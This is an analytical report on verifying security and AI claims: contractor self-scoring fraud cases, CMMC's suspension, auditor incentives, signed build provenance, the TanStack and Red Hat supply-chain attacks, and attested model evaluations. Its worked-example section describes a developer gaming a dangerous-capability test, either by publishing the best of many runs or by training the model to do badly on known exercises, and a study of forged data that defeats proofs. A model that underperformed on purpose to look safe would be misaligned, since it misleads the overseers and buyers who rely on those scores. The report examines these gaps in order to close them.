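Two of the main requirements for antivirus software, installing protection against malicious code and keeping it updated, are worth five points each. A third, regular scanning, is worth three. A laboratory that ran no antivirus software but met every other requirement would score 97. A contractor with no written security plan gets no score, because the assessor has nothing to compare the system with.

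Most contractors score themselves. The Defense Department said in 2020 that it could not send its own staff to inspect about 220,000 contractors every three years, according to the Justice Department's *United States’ Complaint-in-Intervention* (2024). The 2020 rule required a score but set no pass mark. Contractors still had a motive to exaggerate, because their contracts already required them to implement all 110 requirements, and reporting an honest low score meant admitting in writing that they had not.

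### MORSECORP

In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor for the Army and the Air Force, reported a security score of 104 out of 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually -142. The law firm Foley (2025) reports that 78 per cent of the required security measures were missing.

MORSECORP left the 104 on file for another eleven months. It corrected the score in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it about its security.

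The company admitted these facts when it paid $4.6 million to settle the case, according to the Justice Department. It also admitted that it had used an outside email host for more than four years without ensuring that the host met the required standard. Until January 2021, when it submitted its score, it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems. The whistleblower who sued received $851,000.

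The admissions don't establish whether the company knew its score of 104 was false when it first reported it. An error of 246 points is hard to explain as an arithmetic mistake, but an inexperienced company can badly misread the requirements if nobody checks its work. The company lost that excuse in July 2022, when it had the consultant's score and kept its own. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes this as the first False Claims Act settlement based on a contractor's failure to promptly update its score after a lower outside result. Foley noted that the settlement does not indicate that anyone broke in or took protected information.

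The outside consultant had found the problem, but the finding did not help the department because it went to MORSECORP, and an outside check protects the buyer only if the buyer sees the result.

### Georgia Tech

The Georgia Institute of Technology does a great deal of research for the Defense Department through an affiliated corporation. Its Astrolavos Lab worked on identifying who was behind cyberattacks. Two members of the university's cybersecurity team sued in 2022, and the government joined the case in 2024.

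According to the Justice Department's complaint, the university's contracting office told the compliance team that it needed to submit a score for the campus. The campus had hundreds of independent computer systems, including at least one in almost every laboratory, rather than a single system to score. A member of the team wrote a model security plan describing a laboratory that used all of the university's standard security tools. The team scored the model at 98 and in December 2020 submitted that figure for the whole "enterprise".

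The head of the compliance team testified that the team had assessed a "fictitious environment" and that an actual score for the whole campus was "beyond impossible". The official who approved the laboratories' plans did not think that any of them followed the model completely. The government contracts manager testified to warning colleagues that the score could mislead the department.

The Astrolavos Lab never had a score of its own. It ran no antivirus software until December 2021, allegedly because the professor in charge objected, calling it "a nonstarter" in an email. Without antivirus software, the lab could have scored at most 97 on the department's scale, one point short of 98, even if it met every other requirement.

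The cybersecurity staff reported the missing software in late 2021, and the contracting office froze billing on one of the lab's contracts for fear of submitting a false claim. The freeze led the lab to install antivirus software within days, although the university's own policy had already required it for four years.

The university disputed the case, saying in 2024 that the government had told it the research did not need cybersecurity restrictions. It settled in September 2025 for $875,000, with no finding of liability, according to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*. The two whistleblowers shared $201,250. Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025) called the settlement small compared with earlier ones, including Pennsylvania State University's $1.25 million.

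If the allegations are right, no one person had to invent a false score. One employee wrote a model and knew it was a model, colleagues scored it, and the contracting office wanted a score in the system so that the university could bid. An outside assessor would probably have stopped this by asking to see the computers.

### What government auditors found

By the time of these cases, the Defense Department already knew that contractors' claims were unreliable. Its inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors were not consistently following the rules for protecting sensitive information, with failings as basic as weak passwords. In the September 2020 rule that introduced the scores, the department reported that only 36 per cent of the contractors its own assessors had visited had implemented all 110 requirements, which were due by the end of 2017.

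The figure means that bidding for a contract, which counted as a promise to implement the requirements, was poor evidence that a company had done so. It does not mean that 64 per cent had lied, because these contractors were not a random sample and some had plans of action.

*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors' self-reported scores had since reached a record high, but that contractors doubted them. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) described two surveys with a similar result, one by Kiteworks and one by CyberSheath. Both companies sell compliance products and services, so they benefit when contractors worry. Still, a contractor has little reason to say in a survey that its score is too high unless it believes so.

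### The move to outside assessors

In response, the department began developing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019. The programme mostly kept the existing security requirements but changed who checks them. It has three levels.

| Level | What the contractor handles | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information that is not for public release | 15 | The contractor, every year |
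| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or an outside assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | Sensitive information in the highest-priority programmes | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors, every three years, after an outside assessment |

At every level, a senior official must also affirm each year that the company still complies.

CMMC fixed several of the weaknesses that the two cases exposed. An outside assessor records the result in a government system, so a contractor cannot keep a bad score to itself as MORSECORP did. The Department of Defense's *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards* gives a minimum passing score of 88 at Level 2. A contractor that passes with unmet requirements has 180 days to meet them, so it can no longer leave them on a plan of action indefinitely, and it cannot postpone most of the serious ones. The contractor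 still draws the boundary first, but the assessor then examines it.

Self-assessments became a condition of some new contracts on 10 November 2025, in the programme's first phase. In the second phase, from 10 November 2026, many Level 2 contractors would have needed a certificate from an outside assessor.

### Why the Pentagon stopped

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC, its cybersecurity certification programme, and gave a new task force 60 days to review the whole programme. It did not abolish the security requirements. *CMMC* (Alspach, 2026) and *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (Wakeman, 2026) both reported that the first phase remained in effect, so the department can still demand self-assessments.

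The Pentagon suspended CMMC phase 2 mainly because of cost. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reported that government research had suggested the policy would drive many businesses out of defence work, and put small businesses' compliance costs at over $7 billion. Stanciuc's *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (2026) gave a shortage of assessors as a second reason.

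*Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that there were only around 100 outside assessors, when experts thought the CMMC programme needed thousands. The Defense Department had estimated that about 76,600 contractors would eventually need an outside certificate every three years, so 100 assessors would each have had to complete about 255 assessments a year.

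The cost argument is weaker than it looks, because contractors had been obliged to meet the 110 requirements since 2017, so much of the cost of "achieving compliance" should not count as a cost of CMMC. The department estimated that an outside assessment would cost a small company a little over $100,000 every three years, which is a lot for a machine shop with 20 employees. But if suspending the assessments saves companies much more than that, it is because some had not done the work they had already promised to do.

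Davies gave another reason in September, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026). "Compliance doesn't equal security," Davies said, and an assessment captures only a single moment. Davies also complained that CMMC did not address the machinery on manufacturers' production lines. Both criticisms are fair, but they also apply to self-assessment. Without outside assessors, the department still gets an assessment of the same requirements at a single moment, but the contractor conducts it.

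More than 1,100 organisations and groups answered the department's request for comments, and Davies said over half of them supported the pause. Companies that faced an expensive audit had the strongest reason to write in, so that majority is weak evidence about whether the audits were worth having. The department's questions were also mostly about reducing burdens, according to a summary by the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government.

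The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, replied that there was "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification" and that self-assessment had already failed. It has an obvious interest in certification, but the 2020 figures support its claim about self-assessment. Katie Arrington, who helped create CMMC and later acted as the department's chief information officer, argued against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). Davies conceded that the department still had to work out how to prove that contractors follow the rules.

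For now, the department relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government-led ones. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) gave mid-September as the due date for the task force's report and expected the department to reform the programme, not abolish it. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October. No new date for compulsory outside certification appears to be public.

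CMMC, unlike the Common Form, had been written into federal regulations, but an announcement with an implementation memo was enough to stop its most important part.

### Who pays the assessor

Under CMMC, the contractor chooses an assessor from an approved list and pays the fee. The assessor wants to be hired again in three years and recommended to other contractors, and a contractor that fails may not do either. Assessors who help a company prepare cannot certify it for three years afterward, which removes one conflict of interest, but assessors still depend for business on the contractors they assess.

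The shortage of assessors may have been a partial safeguard, because an assessor with a long waiting list has little to lose by failing a client. If the department had recruited the thousands of assessors that experts wanted, contractors would have waited and paid less, but they could also have shopped around for a lenient one.

A consultant who hopes to sell repairs gains by finding faults, whereas a certifier whose client wants to pass gains by overlooking them. The blunt result MORSECORP's consultant gave it is therefore weak evidence that a paid certifier would have been equally frank.

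### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial conducted with the state's environmental regulator. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid a fee the two had agreed on.

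The researchers took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system, which made four changes:

1. The regulator's scheme assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee, set high enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements.
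4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these repeat measurements.

The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. At the end, independent teams measured pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit on particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, which suggests that they chose numbers that would pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants under the new system then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions.

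The last result matters because honest reports alone may not change what anyone does. Plants cleaned up because the regulator could now see the most serious violations, which it was willing to punish. If an agency never turned a supplier away, truthful reports might have much less effect.

The trial is a limited guide to software or defence contracts. The researchers introduced the changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Smoke is also easier to audit than security, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the results. Two honest security assessors might disagree about whether a company reviews its access logs often enough, and the company may have changed its systems between their visits. A back-check could still test simpler facts, such as whether antivirus software is installed.

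American assessors may also have more to lose than the Gujarat auditors did, because they need accreditation and a false certificate could expose them to a lawsuit. But a contractor with millions of dollars at stake has a strong reason to look for a friendly assessor. The unreliability of the old Gujarat audits doesn't show that American certificates are equally unreliable, and nobody appears to have published the repeat checks needed to measure how reliable the American ones are.

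CMMC has only a weak version of the Gujarat safeguards. The department may send its own assessors to any contractor, and their result overrides the certificate. This could work as a back-check if the department picked certified companies at random and published how often its results differed from the certificates. The contractor would still choose and pay the assessor, which the Gujarat scheme did not allow.

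### The European approach

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from 11 December 2027, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, whoever buys them. It sorts products by risk and does not require outside assessment for all of them.

| Group | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary products | Photo editors, games | The manufacturer |
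| Important products, class I | Password managers, browsers, operating systems, network management systems | The manufacturer, if it fully follows an approved European standard; otherwise an outside body |
| Important products, class II | Firewalls, programs that run several virtual computers on one machine | An outside body |
| Critical products | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | An outside body, or a European certification scheme if the Commission requires it |

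The European Commission expected about 90 per cent of products to fall into the first group. This grouping spares most manufacturers the expense that upset American defence contractors and concentrates the limited supply of assessors on the products where a flaw would do the most damage.

Under the Act's categories, SolarWinds's Orion, the program that prompted the American effort, would probably count as a network management system, so its maker could still assess itself if it followed an approved standard. Makers of free and open-source products in the important classes can also assess themselves, instead of getting an outside check, if they publish their technical documentation.

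Self-assessment under the Act carries more risk for the manufacturer than the Common Form did. National authorities can demand the technical file behind a manufacturer's declaration, test the product and order it off the market. Fines for failing to meet the main security requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The authorities do not need to show that the manufacturer knew its declaration was false, so a manufacturer that makes an honest error can lose the right to sell the product.

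The Act leaves a conflict of interest in place, because a manufacturer that needs an outside assessment chooses and pays the body that performs it. These bodies need approval from national authorities, and the Act bars them from tying their assessors' pay to the number or results of assessments. That rule protects individual assessors more than the body itself, which still loses income if a client moves to a competitor.

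## What can signed technical evidence prove?

A signed form depends on the signer's honesty, and an outside assessor can be lenient. A technical attestation partly avoids both problems, because a computer records the work as it happens and anyone can later check whether someone has altered the record. Such a record can prove which process produced a file, or that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the file is safe or that the test was a good one. In May and June 2026, attackers published malicious software with genuine records of this kind.

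### Four building blocks

A hash is the short fingerprint that SBOMs and AIBOMs use to identify a file. With modern hash functions, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish a model's hash to identify it exactly without revealing the model.

A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a private key. The signer uses this key to sign the file's hash and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature against the file. A thief who steals the private key can produce signatures that look just like the owner's.

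A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot quietly change or remove them. The operator combines the hashes of all the entries into a single hash for the whole list. If someone altered an old entry, the combined hash would no longer match the copies that outsiders had kept. Suppliers can also search the log for signatures in their name that they did not make. The operator does not check whether the entries are true.

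Trusted hardware is a sealed area of a processor. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a small, encrypted computer inside a computer. The sealed area should stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside. The chip hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip. A distant buyer can check that signature to learn which program ran, which is called remote attestation. The buyer has to trust the chip maker, and researchers have found several ways to attack these chips.

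### One build record

TanStack is a family of open-source components for building websites. Its developers keep their code on GitHub, build the packages on GitHub's computers, and publish them on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Each package comes with a signed record of how it was made, written in an open format called in-toto. The table shows the four parts of such a record, using details from an analysis by SLSA (2026), the project behind a standard for build security.

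| Part | Purpose | In a TanStack record |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Identifies the file | The package's name and hash |
| Type of statement | Tells the reader's software how to interpret the contents | Build provenance |
| Contents | Describes what happened | A GitHub-hosted machine built the package from the TanStack/router code, following the instructions in release.yml on the main branch |
| Signature | Shows who issued the record | A signature made through Sigstore, a free signing service, under the identity of TanStack's release process |

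A buyer's computer hashes the package, compares the result with the hash in the record's subject and checks the signature. It can then compare the rest of the record with what the buyer expects. An impostor who uploads a fake package under a similar name will fail this last comparison, because they cannot produce a record that names TanStack's code as the source. The same format can carry an SBOM, a security scan or a test score by using a different type of statement.

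The build standard in SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) has three levels, and a buyer can rely more on the record at each higher level.

| Level | What the standard requires | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how someone built the package | Mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version |
| 2 | A hosted build service that makes and signs the record | Impostor packages, and changes after the build |
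| 3 | A build service that also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets out of their reach | One build corrupting another, or forging its record |

### Malware with a genuine record

The details in the TanStack record above come from malicious packages. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). They did it in four steps:

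1. An attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, as anyone can with an open project. A badly configured automatic process ran the proposed code with the project's own access rights.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of reusable files that TanStack's release process would load later.
3. When the release process ran, the planted code ran with it. It searched the build machine's memory and copied a temporary token that identified the process to other services.
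4. The code used the token to publish malicious packages on npm and to obtain valid signatures for their records.

The records accurately showed that TanStack's own release process had run on the expected machine, from the expected code, but the attackers' code was inside that process. A buyer who checked the signature, the repository and the builder would have found nothing wrong. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI.

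Kurmi (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reported on the day of the attack that the packages carried valid Level 3 records. SLSA later corrected this claim, which several other reports had repeated. npm's built-in records reach Level 2, and SLSA argued that a build service that met Level 3 would have blocked the attack. SLSA has its own standard to defend, but it is right on this point, because Level 3 forbids builds from planting files in another build's cache or reaching signing secrets, and the attackers did both. Since security specialists misjudged the level of these records, a purchasing office would probably do no better.

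Level 3 would not have stopped a second attack three weeks later. On 1 June, attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add malicious code to several Red Hat projects without code review, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. They then started the normal build process, which published at least 32 malicious packages with valid records. Together, the packages had about 80,000 downloads a week. Even a perfectly isolated build service would have built the malicious code and signed an accurate record of doing so.

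The infected SolarWinds update had a genuine company signature. Build provenance would not necessarily have exposed the attack either. If the compromised build system had issued a provenance record, that record would probably have listed the right company, source code and process.

### What buyers can add

Other evidence can close some of these gaps. SLSA now has separate requirements for recording how each change entered the source code, including whether anyone reviewed it. A buyer that insisted on evidence of review could have rejected the Red Hat packages. Both of TanStack's publishing runs had failed, so an alert for packages published by failed runs could have caught the attack within minutes. The usual tools for checking records do not look for this.

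Independent rebuilding is a stronger check. A second organisation builds the same source code on its own computers and compares the result with the published file. If the build is reproducible, meaning the same code always produces an identical file, any difference points to tampering. Rebuilding would have exposed the TanStack malware, which came from a poisoned cache, but not the Red Hat malware, which was in the source code.

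Few buyers can check all this evidence for every component they use. SLSA suggests that a trusted verifier could do the work once and publish a signed summary. This is sensible, but it brings back the questions about outside assessors, such as who pays the verifier and who checks its work.

The tools also need to become easier to use. US officials at the July 2025 meeting valued in-toto records, according to Hamer and colleagues, but cited in-toto as an example of an existing tool that is not usable. They wanted a simpler version that covered the whole process.

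### Signing models and recording their training

The simplest technical attestation for an AI model is a signature on its files. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, runs a Model Signing project for this purpose. The signature identifies the issuer but does not show how the developer trained the model, and it is still valid if someone tampered with the weights before they were signed.

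A buyer who wants to know how a model was trained needs a record made during training. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues describe a platform that runs the training itself instead of relying on the developer's account. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings. The platform then trains the model, hashes all inputs and outputs, and issues a signed AIBOM with an in-toto record. The hashing and signing took about 0.4 seconds per job, for jobs lasting from 13 seconds to almost four minutes.

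The platform runs only approved training programs for fairly simple tasks, such as classifying images or data in tables, because developers who could run their own code might be able to falsify the record. A company training a leading model writes much of its own training code and would not accept this restriction. The platform also cannot detect poisoned data, which are valid examples that someone has chosen or altered to corrupt the model. The record would accurately identify the dataset but would not show that it was poisoned.

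Trusted hardware can relax the restriction on code. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes an Intel Labs system that runs each stage of a model's development inside trusted hardware. Each stage's record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a buyer can trace a finished model back to its data. The records go into a version of Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. In preliminary tests, which further trained existing models, the system added less than 8 per cent to training time. The models included BERT (a fairly small language model) and search-ranking models built on others with about two billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights).

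### Proving what is on the model card

A buyer may care more about whether a model's published results are real than about how the developer trained it. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses trusted hardware to produce signed entries for a model card. A program inside the chip can train a model, measure its accuracy or calculate the mix of people in its training data, then sign the result with hashes of the files involved. It can also sign a single answer to prove that a given model produced it from a given input.

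Most of these records add little to the running time; those for training and accuracy added at most 0.35 per cent. Signing a single answer added between 39 and 3,955 per cent, because the chip takes about 30 milliseconds to sign and a small model can answer in less than one. The researchers showed that using an ordinary software key, certified once by the chip, removes most of this delay.

The percentages leave out the baseline overhead of running the model on this hardware. One model with just under two million parameters took almost 60 hours to train inside the chip's protected area. The largest model had 14.7 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a modern chatbot.

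Schnabl and colleagues applied the idea to safety tests. Their system lets a tester evaluate a model without the developer handing it over or the tester revealing its questions. Both load encrypted files into trusted hardware that neither controls. The hardware runs the test and publishes a signed record in a public log, linking the hashes of the model, the test software and the questions to one result. Users can later receive a signed record with each answer, showing that the answer came from the tested model.

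The team tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on Amazon's trusted hardware. The hardware had no graphics chips, which normally run AI models, and produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. At those speeds, a test needing a million tokens of answers would take more than six days instead of about 80 minutes. The paper's introduction gives a cost 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but this figure is for an ordinary processor without the protection. Based on the prices in the paper, the protected version costs about 48 times as much as a graphics chip. The researchers expected newer graphics chips with built-in protection to reduce this to about five times, though in 2025 those chips could not yet protect a model spread across several of them.

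The team also had to compress the model to make it fit. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the original. The system can issue a record showing that the compressed model came from the original, which the paper treats as support for testing the compressed model instead. But the record does not show that the two models perform equally well, and a dangerous ability could be weaker in the compressed model than in the one on sale.

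### Proofs without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers used in it, which for an AI model are the weights. The developer publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed hash of the weights, and then proves that the committed model gave particular answers. The buyer can check this proof without having to trust a chip maker.

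South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed that this could work for test scores, but generating the proofs was slow. For a language model with only 250,000 parameters, proving one token of output took 2,781 seconds, and checking the proof took less than three seconds. A test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would need about 32 days of proving on the same machine, although several machines could share the work. The researchers suggested giving users answers immediately and producing proofs later, or only when someone challenges an answer.

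In November 2025, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) extended the method to a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. The framework splits the calculation into pieces, proves each one and merges the proofs into one whose size does not grow with the model. A buyer can check this small proof quickly, but the developer still needs a lot of computation to make it. In October 2026, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presented a way to prove that a large language model's hidden weights give a claimed value on a declared set of text. An auditor learns that the value is correct and nothing more about the weights.

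The table compares the systems. The costs have different baselines, so they do not rank the systems against one another.

| System | What it proves | Reported cost | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | The platform trained this model on this data with these settings | About 0.4 seconds per job | Small models for images and tables |
| Atlas | Each recorded stage ran the expected software on the expected files | Under 8% more training time | BERT, and models of about 2 billion parameters |
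| Laminator | A training run, accuracy score, data mix or single answer is genuine | At most 0.35% for training and accuracy, 39% to 3,955% for one answer | 12,290 to 14.7 million parameters |
| Attestable Audits | This model got this result with this test software and data | About 48 times the price of a graphics chip | 8 billion parameters, compressed |
| Zero-knowledge test scores (South and colleagues) | A hidden model gave these answers | 2,781 seconds per token for the language model | Up to about 1 million parameters |

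### A worked example

Suppose a developer says its new model is poor at breaking into computers. As evidence, it publishes a signed record that a model with hash h scored s on test set D with software H. The test set contains 500 hacking exercises, the software runs and grades them, and the score is 8 per cent, or 40 exercises completed.

The value of the record depends on who signed it and how the test was run. If only the developer signed it, the buyer knows only that the developer made this claim and cannot later swap in a different model or score. That still has some value, because a specific false statement is easier to sue over than a vague one. If a neutral platform ran the test, the buyer has to trust its operator. Trusted hardware requires trust in the chip maker, and a zero-knowledge proof requires trust in the mathematics and the software that implements it.

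Assume the strongest case, in which the proof is sound. The table lists what it settles and what it leaves open.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which model got the score? | Settled. It was the file with hash h, and a version with further training needs a new record. |
| Which exercises and grading software did the tester use? | Settled. Anyone with access to D and H can confirm that they match and inspect them. |
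| Did this run really produce 8 per cent? | Settled. |
| Is the buyer using the same model? | Settled if the buyer downloads the file and checks its hash. Open if the buyer uses the model over the internet, unless the service also proves which model gives each answer. |
| Did the developer run the test several times and publish the best result? | Open. |
| Did the developer train the model to do badly on these exercises? | Open. |
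| Does the product behave like the model in the test? | Open. The product may add tools, instructions or filters that the test did not include. |
| Do the exercises measure the danger the buyer cares about? | Open. A perfect record of a poor test is still a record of a poor test. |

A developer can make a model look safer without tampering with anything, by running a test repeatedly and publishing the best result, because a model's answers usually vary from run to run. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing each exercise. One run of 500 exercises would typically give a score within about 1.3 percentage points of 10. If the developer ran the test 20 times and published the lowest score, it could expect to report about 7.5 per cent, and the record of that run would be genuine. A transparency log would prevent this only if the developer had to register every run before starting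 it.

Deliberate cheating can do far more damage. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer that knows the test questions in advance. The developer forges training data to make the model behave well on those questions, then trains on it normally. The developer carries out every step that the proof covers honestly, so the proof is valid. In one experiment, a model passed a test that required 99 per cent accuracy but scored only about 30 per cent on new questions of the same kind. Standard statistical checks for differences between the training data and the test data did not detect the forgery.

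The researchers found, without breaking the cryptography, that six of the nine published proof schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. The schemes proved a result on one fixed set of questions, but a reader would naturally take it as evidence about other questions too.

Their remedy is to use test questions that are independent of the model and its training data. In the worked example, the developer would first commit to h, and the auditor would then choose D from exercises the developer had never seen. A public log could show that the commitment came first. The auditor could not safely reuse exercises once the developer had learned much about them, so each new model would need fresh ones. Buyers who wanted to inspect the exercises would have to wait until after the test or trust the auditor's account of them.

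## How complete are model cards and AI bills of materials?

Signed proofs of test results are still mostly research projects, so buyers depend on what developers write about their models. Model cards and AI bills of materials usually include details that a program can fill in, such as a model's name and version, but contain much less information about limitations, safety risks and training data. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) found a safety-risk assessment in fewer than one in ten of the AI bills of materials they generated for popular public models. The leading laboratories publish far more about safety, but they choose what to include, and several have released a model before its safety document or without one.

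### AI fields in the two main formats

Most SBOMs and AIBOMs use one of two open formats. OWASP, a software security group, maintains CycloneDX, and the Linux Foundation hosts SPDX. Both formats first covered ordinary software and later added fields for AI.

In CycloneDX, a model is a component of the type "machine-learning-model". Its entry can contain a machine-readable model card, with sections for the model's design and datasets, its test results, and considerations such as technical limitations, ethical risks and energy use. Datasets can have their own entries. Entries link to longer documents, as in sbomqs' *Minimum Elements*, a developer's plan for a tool that checks AIBOMs.

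SPDX has one group of fields for AI models and another for datasets. The AI group covers training, performance, limitations, energy use, autonomy and the use of sensitive personal information. Its safety-risk field accepts only a grade of serious, high, medium or low, so a developer can fill it in without giving any evidence.

In both formats, the fields about a model's behaviour are optional.

### AIBOMs for 97,940 models

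Erfan and colleagues collected the records of 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, and kept the 97,940 (about 3 per cent) with more than 100 downloads. For each one they ran a free OWASP tool that reads the model's page, including its model card, licence and configuration, and records what it finds in an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) in CycloneDX format. The tool does not test the model or inspect its training, so the AIBOM omits any limitation the publisher did not mention.

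The tool also scores each file out of 100. For each category, it multiplies the share of fields present by the category's weight.

| Category | Weight | Average share of fields present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required structure, such as format and serial number | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata, such as supplier, purpose and autonomy | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic identity, such as name, version and licence | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
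| Model card, such as datasets, limitations and safety risk | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

The tool then deducts points for gaps it treats as serious. A file loses 10 per cent of its points if two or three critical fields are missing and 20 per cent if four or more are. It loses another 5 per cent if five or more important fields are missing. The averages in the table add up to about 57 points, and the average score after deductions was 54.31.

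The counts for individual fields are more informative than the scores:

| Field | Share of AIBOMs containing it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Description of any kind | 99.99% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
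| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% (19 files) |
| Intended use, ethical considerations, performance metrics | 0% |

At least some publishers of popular models have very likely written down what their models are for, so the zeros probably arise because the tool does not copy such statements into the fields it checks. Some of the empty fields, such as "modelExplainability", have names from SPDX, although the tool writes CycloneDX files. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. The tool may also be responsible for many of the placeholder descriptions.

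The tool's limits cannot explain all the gaps, though, because it found much more on some pages than on others. Where a publisher had linked a research paper and declared a dataset, 49 per cent of the AIBOMs listed technical limitations, compared with 7 per cent where the publisher had done neither. Of the 18,667 models with no licence, dataset or paper, 2.87 per cent had listed limitations and 1.33 per cent had a safety-risk assessment. Careful publishers tend to document several things, while many others document almost nothing.

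The results cover only public models on one website, and 84 per cent of those models generate text. The results do not cover AIBOMs that a company might prepare for a customer from its internal records.

### A valid file with almost nothing in it

The invented file below has all the required structure:

```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "serialNumber": "urn:uuid:3e671687-395b-41f5-a30f-a58921a69b79",
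  "version": 1,
  "components": [{
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "example-model",
    "version": "1.0",
    "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-org/example-model@1.0",
    "description": "No description available"
  }]
}
```

A description that gives only a model's name and location would pass a format check, and a simple count of fields would treat it as present. The buyer would still learn nothing about the model's training, licence or faults.

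The scoring makes such files look better than they are. In the study, the lowest shares in the five categories were 100, 40, 71.5, 6 and 50 per cent. A file with the lowest share in every category would earn 49.1 points, or about 46.6 after a 5 per cent deduction, which matches the lowest score any model received. A buyer who saw a score of 47 might assume the file was nearly half complete, when it contained about as little as any file in the study.

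The best score was 68.7, which 269 models shared. Many of these were compressed or republished copies of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen. A copy can inherit the original's documentation, but compression can change how well a model performs, so the original's test results may not apply to the copy.

### What the official lists ask for

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group set out the idea in June 2025 in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*. The G7's cybersecurity agencies published their list of minimum contents on 12 May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The list has 50 elements, by a count of its headings. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects it to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

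The list covers identity and origin in detail but has little about safety. It includes a model's known weaknesses and security metrics, such as how well the model resists manipulation. The "operational performance" entries are for measures such as uptime and response speed. No element covers the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and the model card or system card appears only as a link. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered an element for how autonomously a system acts but left it out, partly because some countries may address the subject in safety rules.

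CISA helped to write the G7 list and has not issued a separate one for AI.

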